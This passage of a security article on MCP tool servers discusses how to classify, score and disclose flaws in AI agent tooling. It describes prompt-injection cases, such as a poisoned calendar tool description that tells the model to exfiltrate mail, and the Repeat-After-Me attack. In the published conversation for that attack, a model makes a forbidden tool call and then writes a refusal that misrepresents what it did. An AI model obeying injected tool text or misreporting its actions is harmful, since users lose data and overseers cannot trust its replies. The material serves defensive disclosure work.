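Taxonomies also become outdated as the protocol changes. Both the Coalition's list and MCP-38 include session hijacking, but the July 2026 revision removed sessions. Those entries now apply only to software that still uses an older revision or keeps its own sessions.

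### Whether two people would choose the same label

A taxonomy is useful for comparing incidents only if different people classify the same incident in the same way. Researchers can test this by having several people independently classify the same incident reports, then comparing how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance.

Neither the evaluation in *MCP-38* nor the Coalition's document includes such a test. OWASP plans to collect feedback on usability and coverage during the MCP Top 10's beta phase, but its roadmap does not mention agreement between raters. "Tool poisoning" counts from two reports therefore have no good basis for comparison, even if both reports use the same list.

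*MCP-38* maps threats inconsistently, so mappings by separate teams would probably differ even more. Its review of existing frameworks places rug pulls in several categories of the agentic list, but its mapping table puts them in only one, and the text below the table counts them among threats with "no OWASP analogue". The table also classifies a hostile sentence in a tool's main description as a supply chain problem, but the same sentence in a parameter's description as "Memory & Context Poisoning".

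People can disagree even about simpler questions, as He and colleagues and Shi and colleagues did about which CVE records concern MCP servers.

### Using a label in an advisory

A label in an advisory should help readers decide what to do. For tool servers, the most useful distinction is whether the hostile change is in the text the model reads or in the server's code, because pinned hashes of tool definitions catch only changes to the text. ATLAS separates the two as AML.T0110.000 and AML.T0110.001, whereas MCP-16 and the Coalition's threat 32 each cover both. For the mail case, the most informative labels are therefore AML.T0109 for the change and AML.T0110.000 for the text.

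The other lists are useful for other readers. The Coalition's categories can help a client developer see which control is missing. For each threat, *MCP-38* lists countermeasures that a writer can use as a starting point for advice. OWASP's broad categories work well in a summary for managers. None of these labels replaces the CWE weakness type in a CVE record.

Three of the lists use almost identical identifiers, so writers should also give the names of the scheme and the category. A reader who looks up the wrong identifier would find a plausible page about a different problem. MCP03 is tool poisoning in the OWASP list, MCP-03 is replay attacks and session hijacking in *MCP-38*, and MCP-T3 is input validation failures in the Coalition's list.

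An advisory that cites an ATLAS identifier should also give the release number, because a later release can redefine or remove the identifier. The *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* page in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, gives an older definition of AML.T0110 that covers only harmless tools that an attacker compromises after they are in use. The definition in the July 2026 ATLAS release also includes tools that were malicious when first published. Another D3FEND page, *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, describes AML.T0104, which is missing from the July release. AML.T0115.002 now covers the same act.

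## Weakness identifiers and severity scores

A CVE record usually gives a weakness type and a severity score, and both are hard to apply to flaws that depend on a model. The weakness type identifies a cause, while most terms for tool-server flaws describe attacks. The score is a single number for a product, but the harm from a poisoned tool description depends on the model, the host's approval settings and what else the user has connected.

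### How CWE sorts causes

A CWE entry describes a mistake, such as leaving a file name unchecked. A rug pull is an attack, so CWE classifies the mistake that let it work, such as a host's failure to compare a tool's new description with the one the user approved. A developer can fix that mistake in the host.

CWE entries range from pillars, the most abstract, to variants, the most specific. The pillar CWE-707, for example, covers any failure to make data safe before passing it on. Classes are narrower, such as CWE-77 for injection into any kind of command. Base entries, such as CWE-78 for operating-system commands, are detailed enough that a reader can infer how to find and prevent the mistake. Variants usually concern one language or technology. A CVE record should normally cite a base entry or a variant, because a developer could not work out what to repair from "improper neutralization"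 alone.

CWE also has views and groupings, which collect entries on a theme. They do not describe mistakes themselves, so they do not belong in a CVE record.

### The view of AI-related weaknesses

In April 2026, version 4.20 of the CWE catalogue added CWE-1448, a view of weaknesses related to AI. The view contains 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses. Thirteen are general mistakes that often occur in software that uses AI, such as path traversal, command injection and missing authorization, and the other four are specific to AI.

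| Entry | The mistake | Bearing on tool servers |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system, such as an image classifier, cannot cope with inputs altered to fool it | Slight |
| CWE-1426 | A product does not check a model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | A host runs a model's tool call unchecked |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from telling the data from the developer's instructions | A host puts a server's text in the model's context |
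| CWE-1434 | A model runs with settings that produce too many wrong outputs | May explain a bad call that no attacker caused |

According to a note in the view, AI attacks are hard to separate from weaknesses partly because research has concentrated on attacks and on how people build AI systems. The note also attributes many reported AI vulnerabilities to weaknesses found in most kinds of software, which is consistent with the published tool-server records.

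MITRE's entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, has the same problem. It gives "prompt injection" as another name for the weakness, but describes the term as "attack-oriented" and applies it to altered prompts regardless of which weakness allowed the change. Two records that mention prompt injection may therefore describe vulnerabilities with different causes.

### What CWE 5.0 changed

CWE 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), it added sixteen weaknesses. Apparently none of them is specific to agents or tools. MITRE's list of changes since 4.20 shows that the AI-specific grouping still has the same four entries. The injection grouping, which contains CWE-1427, has no new members either.

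The evidence is less firm for general weaknesses that agents share with other software, because the membership of that grouping changed. The groupings for access control and component interaction also changed. The new weakness that MITRE discusses at greatest length, CWE-1461, concerns differences between a simulated hardware design and the circuit built from it.

The new "overlaps" relation is potentially more useful. CWE could already link two entries as parent and child or as peers. The new relation marks the uncommon case in which two entries partly overlap in what they describe, and a note can explain how they differ. This would help with tool poisoning, where several entries each describe part of the mistake. Someone who searched for one entry would learn to search for the other, and a record writer could correctly choose either.

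MITRE has not yet applied the relation to prompt injection. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which reproduces the entry as of 5.0, shows only one relation, to the parent CWE-77. The revised entry does use the AI life-cycle phases introduced in 5.0, and lists training as a phase where the weakness can arise. Programs that still read the older data format can use a parallel release, 4.21, which gives some of the new information only as notes.

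### Entries for poisoned descriptions

A calendar server's tool description might contain an instruction to forward the user's mail. The host's mistake, if it made one, is putting a third party's text where the model will read it as instructions. CWE-1427 is the closest entry, but it fits imperfectly. A tool description is third-party text, and MITRE's mapping advice is that another entry may be needed when a prompt contains third-party text that the product should not have trusted. The advice does not name that entry.

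The recommended repair does not work well for tool descriptions either. MITRE's example is a program that asks a chatbot to compare two CWE numbers, and the repair is to reject any input that isn't a CWE number. A tool description has to be free text that tells the model what to do, so no fixed format would keep the useful instructions and exclude the hostile ones.

A record can list several weakness types, and some CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) add a second to cover what the first leaves out. For a flaw in the agent software DeepSeek-Reasonix, the vulnerability database VulDB added CWE-349, which covers treating untrusted data as trusted because it arrived together with trusted data. CWE-349 describes the shared context well. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes two flaws in Theia, a code editor, through which a hostile repository could steer the editor's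 AI. The Eclipse Foundation added CWE-829, which covers including functionality from an untrusted source. For a poisoned description, CWE-1427 with CWE-349 seems the best pair, because a description is data and CWE-829 concerns functionality.

CWE-1426 fits a different mistake in the same attack. If a host's policy is to ask before sending mail, but it runs the model's call without asking, the developer can add the missing check without changing the prompt. The entry fits poorly when the host has no such policy, because there is nothing to check the output against.

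Existing records apply CWE-1427 to flaws well outside its definition. The MCP Calculate Server passed mathematical expressions to a function that runs them as code. Its record correctly cites code injection (CWE-94), but it also cites CWE-1427 and has "Prompt Injection" in its title, although the faulty line plays no part in building a prompt.

Amazon's record for the consent bypass in Strands Agents Tools cites only CWE-1427. The fix moved a setting out of the model's control and did not change the prompt, so CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision, would describe the cause better. CIRCL lists 29 records under CWE-1427, but that number is not a reliable count of prompt-construction flaws.

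### Entries for drift

Each kind of drift has at least one candidate, except a change in how a model reads an unchanged text.

| Flaw | Candidate | Why it fits | Where it fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host keeps an approval after the tool's definition changes | CWE-367, time of check to time of use | The approval is the check and each later call is a use | The title calls it a race condition, but an operator can take months |
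| The same flaw | CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity | The host does not check the new text against the approved one | The text is authentic, since it does come from the operator |
| The protocol has no built-in way to show that a definition is unchanged | CWE-353, missing support for integrity check | A hash sent with the definition would reveal a change | The entry concerns data altered in transit, and the operator could send a new hash with the new text |
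| A host fetches and runs the newest release at every start | CWE-494, download of code without integrity check | Nobody compares the release with an approved copy | A hostile release from the genuine publisher can pass checks of origin and integrity |
| A registry name leads to a new operator | CWE-345 | The client accepts the new operator as the old one | The new operator may hold the domain legitimately |
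| A new model reads an unchanged description differently | None | | No text or code is wrong |

CWE-367 is the best choice for a host that keeps relying on an old approval, because it places the mistake in the host's code and suggests the repair of checking again before use. CWE-345 is a broad class and could lead a developer to add signatures, which would not stop an operator from signing a hostile update. For `postmark-mcp`, Snyk's choice of CWE-506, embedded malicious code, is the clearest, though it describes what the attacker put in the package rather than a developer's mistake.

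CWE-1434 covers badly chosen model settings, such as how much randomness the model uses. It doesn't fit a change in how text is interpreted after a switch to a new model, because the host's developer may leave every setting as it was.

### Entries for capability abuse

CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, covers software that runs with more authority than its task requires. CWE lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for it. CWE-250 describes the GitHub case, in which the agent's token gave access to private repositories although the user had asked about a public one. It is a good label for a server that requires such a broad token or uses one by default, but if the user chose the token, the fault is not in any release of the server.

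CWE-441 covers confused deputies, although MITRE dropped that nickname from the entry's title in CWE 5.0. In this weakness, a program passes on a request without preserving who made it, so the recipient takes the program for the source. This happens when a stranger's email leads an AI assistant to send something, because the mail provider sees only the user's token. The implied fix, tracking where each request came from, is hard to apply to agents because a model draws on its whole context to write a call, and the host usually cannot tell which sentence caused it.

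CWE-862, missing authorization, fits the frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic examined, which by default run a payout without checking the account against a policy. It fits the mail assistant less well, because the user has the right to send mail and an ordinary authorization check would pass. Nothing checks whether this message, to this recipient, serves the user's request.

CWE-435, "Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities", almost exactly describes the file reader and the page fetcher that leak a contract together. But it is a pillar, a category too abstract to guide a repair. And because neither server is flawed on its own, there would be no CVE record in which to list it.

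### What CVSS measures

To score a vulnerability with CVSS, the scorer chooses a value for each of several metrics, and a published method turns the choices into a score. The choices are written as a string called a vector, in which AV:N, for example, means that the attack can come over a network. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use, and many records include a score from each.

Some CVSS metrics describe the attack: where it comes from (AV), how complex it is (AC), what privileges the attacker needs (PR) and whether a user has to take part (UI). Version 4.0 adds attack requirements (AT), which are conditions the attack needs but the attacker does not control. The other metrics rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 rates harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately, whereas 3.1 has one set of ratings and a "scope" metric for harm that spreads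 beyond the vulnerable component.

| What varies between users | Metric in 4.0 | Metric in 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| How readily the model follows hostile text | AT: none or present | AC: low or high |
| Whether the host asks before a call | UI: none, passive or active | UI: none or required |
| Which other tools and accounts the agent can use | Harm to the vulnerable and later systems | Harm, and scope |

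AT was designed for conditions such as a race, where an attacker may need several attempts. A model that follows hostile text only some of the time is similar. But AT has only two values, so the most and least resistant models in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests would get the same rating.

Scorers also disagree about how to apply these metrics. GCVE and CIRCL reproduce the records behind the scores below, all for flaws labelled CWE-1427.

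| Product | What the attacker's text can do | Scorer | AT and UI in 4.0 | Score in 4.0 | Score in 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Agents Tools, `python_repl` | Run Python code without approval | Amazon | Present, none | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Vibe-Trading | Run system commands, with no approval step | VulnCheck | None, passive | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Context7 | Steal credentials and delete files through a connected agent | VulnCheck | None, passive | 6.4 | 9.0 |
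| Strands Agents Tools, `environment` | Reveal passwords and keys | Amazon | Present, active | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Vikunja | Change a developer's files or run commands | VulnCheck | Present, passive | 2.1 | 3.7 |

In both Amazon flaws, a crafted prompt gets the model to switch off a protection, yet Amazon recorded no user interaction for `python_repl` and active interaction for `environment`. Someone may have to give the agent a task in both cases. Amazon also translated "attack requirements present" into high complexity in one 3.1 score and low complexity in the other. VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CNA, rated the harm as low for Vikunja and high for Vibe-Trading, although both agents could be made to run commands. Part of the gap in their scores is justified, because an attacker needs write access to a project in Vikunja but only a web page or document for Vibe-Trading.

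A flaw's severity score can depend heavily on where the scorer draws the boundary of the vulnerable system. Context7, a tool server that supplies software documentation to coding agents, passed on hostile text that someone had entered as custom instructions. VulnCheck recorded no harm to Context7 itself and high harm to other systems. The flaw is critical under CVSS 3.1, which raises the score when harm spreads, but medium under CVSS 4.0, which gives less weight to harm to other systems. If VulnCheck had counted the agent's machine as part of the vulnerable system and kept every other choice the same, the 4.0 score would have been 8.6.

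### One poisoned description, scored twice

Suppose a host's developer accepts that passing tool descriptions the user hasn't seen to the model is a vulnerability. A hostile calendar server's description tells the model to collect the user's private information and send it away. One user has also connected a mail server, and the host runs its tools without asking. Another user has connected only the calendar server, so the model can reveal only text from the conversation, by putting it in the arguments of a calendar call.

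| Configuration | Version | Start of the vector | Harm ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail connected, no approval | 4.0 | `AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P` | High for confidentiality, none otherwise | 6.0 (medium) |
| Mail connected, no approval | 3.1 | `AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:R/S:U` | High for confidentiality, none otherwise | 5.3 (medium) |
| Calendar only | 4.0 | `AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P` | Low for confidentiality, none otherwise | 2.3 (low) |
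| Calendar only | 3.1 | `AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:R/S:U` | Low for confidentiality, none otherwise | 3.1 (low) |

The text arrives over the network, and the attacker needs no account on the user's machine. AT:P, and AC:H in version 3.1, reflect the chance that the model ignores the text. User interaction is passive because the user connects the server and uses the assistant without knowingly helping the attack. In the vectors, the host and the accounts it can reach count as one system, and the leak is the only harm rated, so the two configurations differ only in confidentiality impact.

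The approval setting has little effect on the severity scores, even though a prompt that shows an unfamiliar recipient could stop most of these attacks. If the user with the mail server turns approval on, someone has to accept each outgoing message, so UI:P becomes UI:A and the 4.0 score drops from 6.0 to 5.9. The 3.1 score does not change, because that version has only one value for any user interaction.

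The score rises more if using an assistant doesn't count as user interaction, which is how Amazon scored `python_repl`. With UI:N and everything else the same, the mail case scores 8.2 in version 4.0. Anyone who publishes a score for a flaw like this should explain that choice, since it alone moves the score from medium to high.

CVSS base scores assume a configuration in which the attack works, so the developer would normally publish 6.0. Users can adjust that score with environmental metrics, which replace the published values with ones for their own installation, but they need to know which values depend on their set-up.

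In the CVE record format, each score can carry a scenario that describes when it applies. In the records that GCVE reproduces, the scenario is "GENERAL" wherever the field appears. The host's developer could publish two scores, one for "mail connected, calls run without approval" and one for "no other tools connected". A scanner that reads a single number might still pick either, so the higher score should stay the general one.

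### Proposed alternatives

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, adds the agent's own properties to a CVSS score:

AIVSS = ((CVSS base score + agentic risk score) ÷ 2) × threat multiplier × mitigation factor

The agentic risk score is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. They include whether the agent acts without human approval, whether it can use outside tools, whether it works with other agents and how unpredictable it is. CVSS captures these properties badly or leaves them out.

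In the mail case, suppose the ten factors add up to 7 and both multipliers are 1. The result is (6.0 + 7) ÷ 2, or 6.5. If turning approval on lowers the autonomy factor from 1 to 0, the result becomes (5.9 + 6) ÷ 2, or about 6.0. The approval setting changes this score by roughly half a point, compared with 0.1 in CVSS.

The averaging lowers the score of any flaw whose CVSS score exceeds the agentic risk score, even with both multipliers at 1. The `python_repl` flaw would fall from 9.2 to 8.1 in an agent rated 7, although autonomy makes running code without approval more dangerous. The factors also describe the agent more than the flaw, so every flaw in one agent gets the same addition. The maker of a mail server used by many hosts has no single agent to rate.

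AVE is a catalogue of attacks on agents, scored with AIVSS, that anyone can read without an account. Each record describes how an attack looks in text, with examples, signs of compromise, ways to detect it and advice on repair, and links it to OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS. A CVE record has no comparable field for what hostile text looks like, so AVE could be useful to a developer writing a scanner for tool descriptions. But it cannot replace a CVE record, because it describes patterns of attack, and an administrator also needs to know which product and versions to update.

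Neither scheme appears much in CVE records. Twelve of the records that GCVE and CIRCL list under CWE-1427, published between May and November 2026, all have CVSS scores, but none has an AIVSS score or refers to AVE. The CVE record format allows scores from other systems, so it does not prevent their use.

In eleven of the twelve, CISA uses that space for SSVC, a scheme for deciding how urgently to respond. It records whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, and whether the technical impact is partial or total. For Context7, the values are none, no and total. They avoid the dispute between 6.4 and 9.0, but they don't cover approval settings or other tools either.

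### Writing a record without a second reader

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to enrich most CVE records by adding its own severity scores, weakness types and product data, but it cut this back in 2026. CNAs can no longer count on NVD to fill in fields they leave empty. If a CNA chooses a doubtful value, an NVD analyst is also less likely to publish a different one beside it.

In all twelve CWE-1427 records, the CNA supplied the CVSS score and the weakness type, and CISA added only SSVC data. For these flaws, the person writing the record largely decides whether an administrator sees a medium or a critical problem.

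Scores missing from NVD can also be missing from publications that rely on its data. SingCERT's *Security Bulletin* (2026), a weekly digest from Singapore's computer emergency response team, takes its entries from NVD and sorts them by CVSS version 3 score. It sends readers back to NVD for flaws that have no score, but there may still be none there.

A vulnerability record should include both a CVSS 3.1 and a CVSS 4.0 vector. The Theia record for hostile prompt templates has only a 4.0 score, 8.4, so a digest sorted by version 3 score cannot rank it. If a flaw depends on the model, the advisory should also name the model, approval setting and connected tools that the scorer assumed, because NVD is now less likely to determine them and readers cannot infer them from the vector.

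## Reporting and publishing a flaw

An advisory comes near the end of a process that can take months. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the responsible party privately, allows time for a fix, and publishes on an agreed date or once a deadline has passed. For the mail server that saves attachments without checking their file names, the steps would be:

1. The finder works out whose code contains the mistake and looks for a private contact, such as an address in the project's SECURITY.md file or GitHub's form for private reports.
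2. The finder sends a report with the affected version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the harm it allows, and proposes a publication date.
3. The maintainer reproduces the flaw or explains why it is not one.
4. The maintainer writes a fix, and the finder tests it with several kinds of hostile file name.
5. If the flaw qualifies, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) reserves an identifier, which it can do while the flaw is still secret.
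6. The maintainer releases the fixed version and publishes the advisory, and the CNA publishes the CVE record.

### Finding the responsible party

The code behind one tool call may come from several projects. OX Security first noticed a command-execution problem in GPT Researcher, which let a user supply the command that starts a tool server. According to ITPro, the researchers first assumed the fault was in a LangChain adapter that GPT Researcher used, then traced it further back to the official software kit. Neither LangChain nor Anthropic considered it a flaw, and the researchers reported the affected applications one by one.

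A flaw can also be present in an adapted server but not in the original project. JPMorgan Chase published a documentation-search server that it had adapted from an Amazon Web Services project. One of the adapted server's tools fetched any web address the caller supplied, which the Amazon version never did (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*). A report to Amazon would therefore have gone to the wrong team.

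| Where the fault lies | Whom to tell first | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The server's own code | The server's maintainer | Many projects list no security contact |
| Code adapted from another project | The maintainer of the copy, and of the original if it has the same mistake | The two versions may differ |
| An official software kit | The kit's maintainers | They may consider the behaviour intended |
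| A host that hides arguments or keeps old approvals | The host's developer | The developer may blame the server |
| A live server without a login | The operator, if necessary through the hosting company | The address may not reveal who runs it |
| A server that is hostile on purpose | The registry or hosting company | A warning to the author gives them time to hide evidence |

The last row reverses the usual order because of cases like `postmark-mcp`, whose developer deleted the package when Koi questioned him.

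Padilla found that most developers of the servers he tested were individuals, and many had no security contact or process for handling reports. He reported flaws mainly through GitHub's advisory system, and opened an issue in the project's repository when private reporting was unavailable. Anyone can read an issue on a public repository, so the reporter should use it to request a private contact, without describing the flaw. Some developers fixed the problem within 24 hours, others did not answer for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) tried to copy 1,847 public tool-server repositories and found that 69 were already deleted or private.

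If nobody answers and the flaw falls outside every other CNA's scope, a CNA of last resort can decide whether to assign an identifier. At the CVE Program's July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA said that these CNAs often have to decide with incomplete technical information. AI tools make this more common because they find flaws in forgotten dependencies and abandoned projects. If an owner turns up later, the CNA may have to hand over the record.

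### Evidence when the outcome varies

To demonstrate the attachment flaw, the finder only needs to call the tool directly with a hostile file name and show that a file appears in the wrong folder. No model takes part, so the result should be the same every time.

Ananto and colleagues recommend this separation for ordinary bugs that an attacker reaches through a model. A tool should treat every argument that fits its schema as potentially hostile, and a researcher can show separately how an attacker would get a model to produce one. In their comparison of testing programs, one program had a model call a server for the content system Directus to test a suspected request-forgery flaw. The model supplied a harmless public address, so the test did not confirm the flaw, but direct calls with hostile addresses did. A maintainer who tried to reproduce the flaw only through an agent might have rejected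 a correct report.

Interpretation flaws have no such shortcut, because the model's response is part of the flaw. If a poisoned calendar description redirects mail, others can't check the flaw when the reporter states only that the attack worked on their own machine.

| What the report should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model's exact version, and the test date if a company hosts it | The same attack can succeed often on one model and almost never on another |
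| Settings, such as randomness and reasoning, and the host's own instructions | Reasoning, for example, can change the success rate sharply |
| The host's version and approval settings | An approval prompt may stop the call |
| Every connected tool, with its full definition and position in the list | Other tools and their order affect which one the model chooses |
| The user's request, word for word | The attack may work only with certain requests |
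| What counts as success | A model may attempt a call that never delivers any data |
| The number of trials and of successes | A single success gives no rate |
| The log of tool calls | The model's words may not match what it did |

An attack that Ananto and colleagues call Repeat-After-Me shows why the log matters. The attacker writes the text of a tool call and asks the model to repeat it, and the software around the model runs the repeated text as a real call. In the published conversation, the model first refused, then made the call after a second request. Once the tool had run, the model wrote another refusal, so someone who read only the replies would conclude that it had resisted.

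The researchers name the model (Llama 3.1 8B), the versions of the surrounding software, the randomness setting and the tools, which makes the test easy to repeat. They also reproduced the behaviour in six agent frameworks. But one conversation does not show how often the attack works on that model.

Setting a model's randomness to zero does not make a test fully repeatable. The same paper presents ToFu, a program that looks for flaws by sending tools many generated inputs. The researchers ran it three times with identical saved replies from the model, so only the choice of inputs could vary. The runs reported 436, 428 and 427 candidate bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. Because individual findings can change even when the total is stable, a finder should repeat each one before reporting it.

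A success rate measured in only a few trials is imprecise. If an attack works in 8 of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. If it works in 80 of 100, the interval runs from about 71% to 87%. A maintainer also needs the rate to decide how many attempts a check requires. If an attack works one time in ten, the maintainer needs to run it 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

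If an attack worked 10% of the time before a fix, ten failed attempts afterwards are weak evidence that the fix works, because there is about a 35% chance of seeing ten failures even if it did nothing. A low success rate is also no reason to dismiss a report, since an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people.

### Six months for the Git server

Cyata reported the flaws in Anthropic's Git server in June 2025, and version 2025.12.18 fixed them in December, according to TechRadar. Anthropic accepted the findings only in September, and Cyata published them in January 2026.

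Padilla gives maintainers 90 days from the date he notifies them. For the Git server, that deadline would have passed in September, about three months before users had a fixed version. Waiting to publish kept the method from attackers who had not found it themselves, but it also left users without a warning for half a year. They could have protected themselves by not running the server alongside a tool that writes files.

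TechRadar found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. This is only mildly reassuring, because such an attack would consist mostly of ordinary-looking tool calls, which a victim could easily miss.

Part of the delay probably occurred because Cyata's first report covered only the missing path checks, and a second had to show what an attacker could do with them. A finder can save time by demonstrating the worst realistic result in the first report. However, vendors that insist on a complete attack discourage people who can spot a missing check but don't have time to exploit it.

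Closing a report as a duplicate can lead to early publication. *MCP Security Research* (felixbillieres) describes how a malicious server could make the official Python and TypeScript kits fetch an address of its choice during login. The flaw also affected Claude Desktop and Claude Code. Anthropic's disclosure programme closed the report as a duplicate, and the researcher then published the full technical details. A vendor can reduce this risk by telling the second finder the planned publication date and sharing the credit.

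### One mistake in several servers

In May 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued that server-side request forgery was a structural problem in MCP servers, which would mean that teams with no shared code would make the same mistake. By October, according to Stanciuc, five organisations had fixed the flaw in their own servers after he reported it.

| Organisation | What was wrong or what changed | Severity and identifier |
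|---|---|---|
| Google, MCP Toolbox for Databases | The server did not restrict redirects or check the destination's IP address | 8.0 (high), CVE-2026-14540 |
| JPMorgan Chase | One of two fetching tools did not use the list of allowed domains | Medium, according to Mohiuddin |
| Weaviate, a database company | It limited a module's endpoint settings to Google's own hosts | None reported |
| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | The server for its open-data platform fetched addresses that others supplied | None reported |
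| The city of Tangerang, Indonesia | The same type of flaw | None reported |

Google's advisory covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and credits Mohiuddin. In September, the security company Rapid7 also fixed a flaw he found. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* (2026) lists it as CVE-2026-97228, and *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) gives its severity as 2.7. The gap between 2.7 and 8.0 is a reason to assess each server separately, because the harm depends on what the server can reach.

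Mohiuddin calls his attacks "protocol pivoting" because a hostile instruction enters through one agent and then reaches another that trusts internal senders. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers this a form of prompt injection. Their disagreement is about how the request arrives. Google fixed the flaw by adding a guard against DNS rebinding and lists of allowed and blocked addresses. These defenses work however the request arrives, so "server-side request forgery" is the more useful label for the maintainer.

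Separate reports let each team fix its server at its own pace, but the first public advisory also shows attackers what to look for in the others. A general warning to all developers could help, and Mohiuddin had tried one in June. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft he submitted to the internet's main standards body, lists recurring mistakes and describes a program that detects them.

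Under the MCP specification, servers MUST validate tool inputs and control access, so the draft goes too far when it states that the specification has no binding security requirements. Five teams left out similar checks despite this general requirement.

### 253 flaws in 118 servers

Ananto and colleagues raise the same questions on a larger scale. Their program reads a tool's description, works out what each argument stands for, and selects suitable checks from a set of 74. It then spends 60 seconds sending hostile values to the tool. It reports a possible flaw if the tool does something dangerous or accepts a value it should have refused.

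An analysis of 273 servers found 508 candidate vulnerabilities. Manual review removed 103 that were not vulnerabilities and 152 duplicates, leaving 253 flaws that affected 343 tools in 118 servers.

| Type of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Reflected output: a tool returns dangerous input unescaped | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection: input can forge entries in a log | 58 |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 |
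| Data exfiltration | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the 253 flaws, and their effect depends on where the text goes next. Reflected output, for example, becomes cross-site scripting only if a browser renders it. The flaws therefore don't all warrant equally urgent advisories, although the 64 path traversal flaws alone would justify a good number.

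Manual review also improved the reports a maintainer would receive. It traced thirteen findings in a WordPress server to one flaw, which one report could cover. The program reported request forgery in a tool that takes screenshots of web pages, and a person who repeated the test found that the tool would also open files on the server's disk.

The paper describes a report to the maintainers of the LangGraph framework about the missing check behind Repeat-After-Me, but does not describe any to the maintainers of the 118 servers. Reporting the flaws to them would take months. Padilla filed 68 advisories in about ten weeks. At that rate, one person would need about 37 weeks to file 253 advisories, or roughly 17 weeks to file one per server.

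Testing can do damage. During the runs, one server deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it had not opened. Ananto and colleagues recommend testing in a sandbox, which is possible with a copy of the code but not with someone else's live server. On a live server, Padilla used only harmless probes and kept none of the data.

### More reports than people can check

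The CVE Program's July forum drew registrations from more than 700 people in 70 countries. Some participants said they had at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before. Ken Williams of Broadcom described companies that find a flaw internally and then receive outside reports of it months later. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that GitHub, the CNA for many open-source projects, had published more than 7,000 identifiers by August, and that CISA was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time.

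Participants disagreed about whether reports were getting better. Some saw better proofs of concept and fewer obvious fabrications, while many said polished reports now take longer to disprove. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli told a conference audience in August that most AI-generated reports had become valid, but that the wrong ones were so convincing that a maintainer might find it easier to apply the suggested fix than to check the claim.

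Other speakers doubted that volume was the right measure. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that a growing catalogue shows people are finding and naming more flaws, and that only a small share need urgent action. This argument is reasonable for an administrator who can sort flaws by risk, but less helpful to a volunteer who maintains a tool server and has to read each report to learn whether it is urgent.

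Speakers agreed more on what makes a good report. They asked for short reports with a proof of concept, a test and, where possible, a proposed patch. They also wanted finders to confirm results themselves, since some AI-written reports mention files or functions that don't exist.

Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models tend to inflate severity. He said they do better when they rate each CVSS metric against its definition than when they produce a score directly. A team at the University of California, Irvine is building a program called MINT that checks whether the files mentioned in a report exist and rates severity according to the project's own policy.

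Maintainers can prevent some mistaken reports by publishing that policy. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that files such as SECURITY.md give AI systems context that reduces false positives. In Ananto and colleagues' comparison, one testing program counted a tool for running AppleScript, a language that automates Mac programs, as exploited because it ran a command it received. A sentence in the project's policy stating that the tool runs any code the caller sends would have made clear that this was intended behavior. It would also warn users to keep approval on.

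### How much detail to publish

Attackers reportedly exploited CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in LangFlow, within 20 hours of its disclosure. Few organisations can test and install an update that fast, and hundreds of copies of LangFlow were exposed to the internet. This is a strong argument for releasing the fix first and holding back a working attack until operators have had time to update.

But LangFlow's code is public, so anyone can compare the faulty version with the fixed one and see what changed. An advisory that describes the flaw only as "improper input handling" would then hide more from administrators than from attackers. Administrators need to know which function is exposed and whether an attacker needs a login, so that they can block access before they update. Developers of similar software also need to know the cause. Five teams made Mohiuddin's mistake, and a sixth could find it in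 its own code after reading a clear account of Google's.

Withholding the details of an attack protects users more for some flaws than for others. Once people know that a screenshot tool opens any address, the attack is obvious, so withholding the exact address gives almost no protection. The Git server attack took several steps in the right order across two servers, so withholding the sequence could delay attackers longer.

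Much of a poisoned description's value to an attacker is in its wording, because small changes can decide whether a model obeys. The public advisory can name the field that held the text and describe what the text made the model do and what signs it left in the log. The finder can send the exact text privately to the maintainer and to scanner developers. Outside researchers can't check the reported success rate without the text, so the finder should publish it once the fix is widely in use.

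The hardest decision is whether to name a server whose flaw has not been fixed. Stanciuc reported Mohiuddin's statement that five US federal MCP servers, one of them for Veterans Affairs claims, still had open findings. Publicity may push an agency to act, and people whose claims pass through the server have an interest in knowing, but naming servers also gives attackers a short list of places to look. Publication is easier to defend if the operator has missed a stated deadline and the notice includes something users can do.

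### Hosted servers that change without notice

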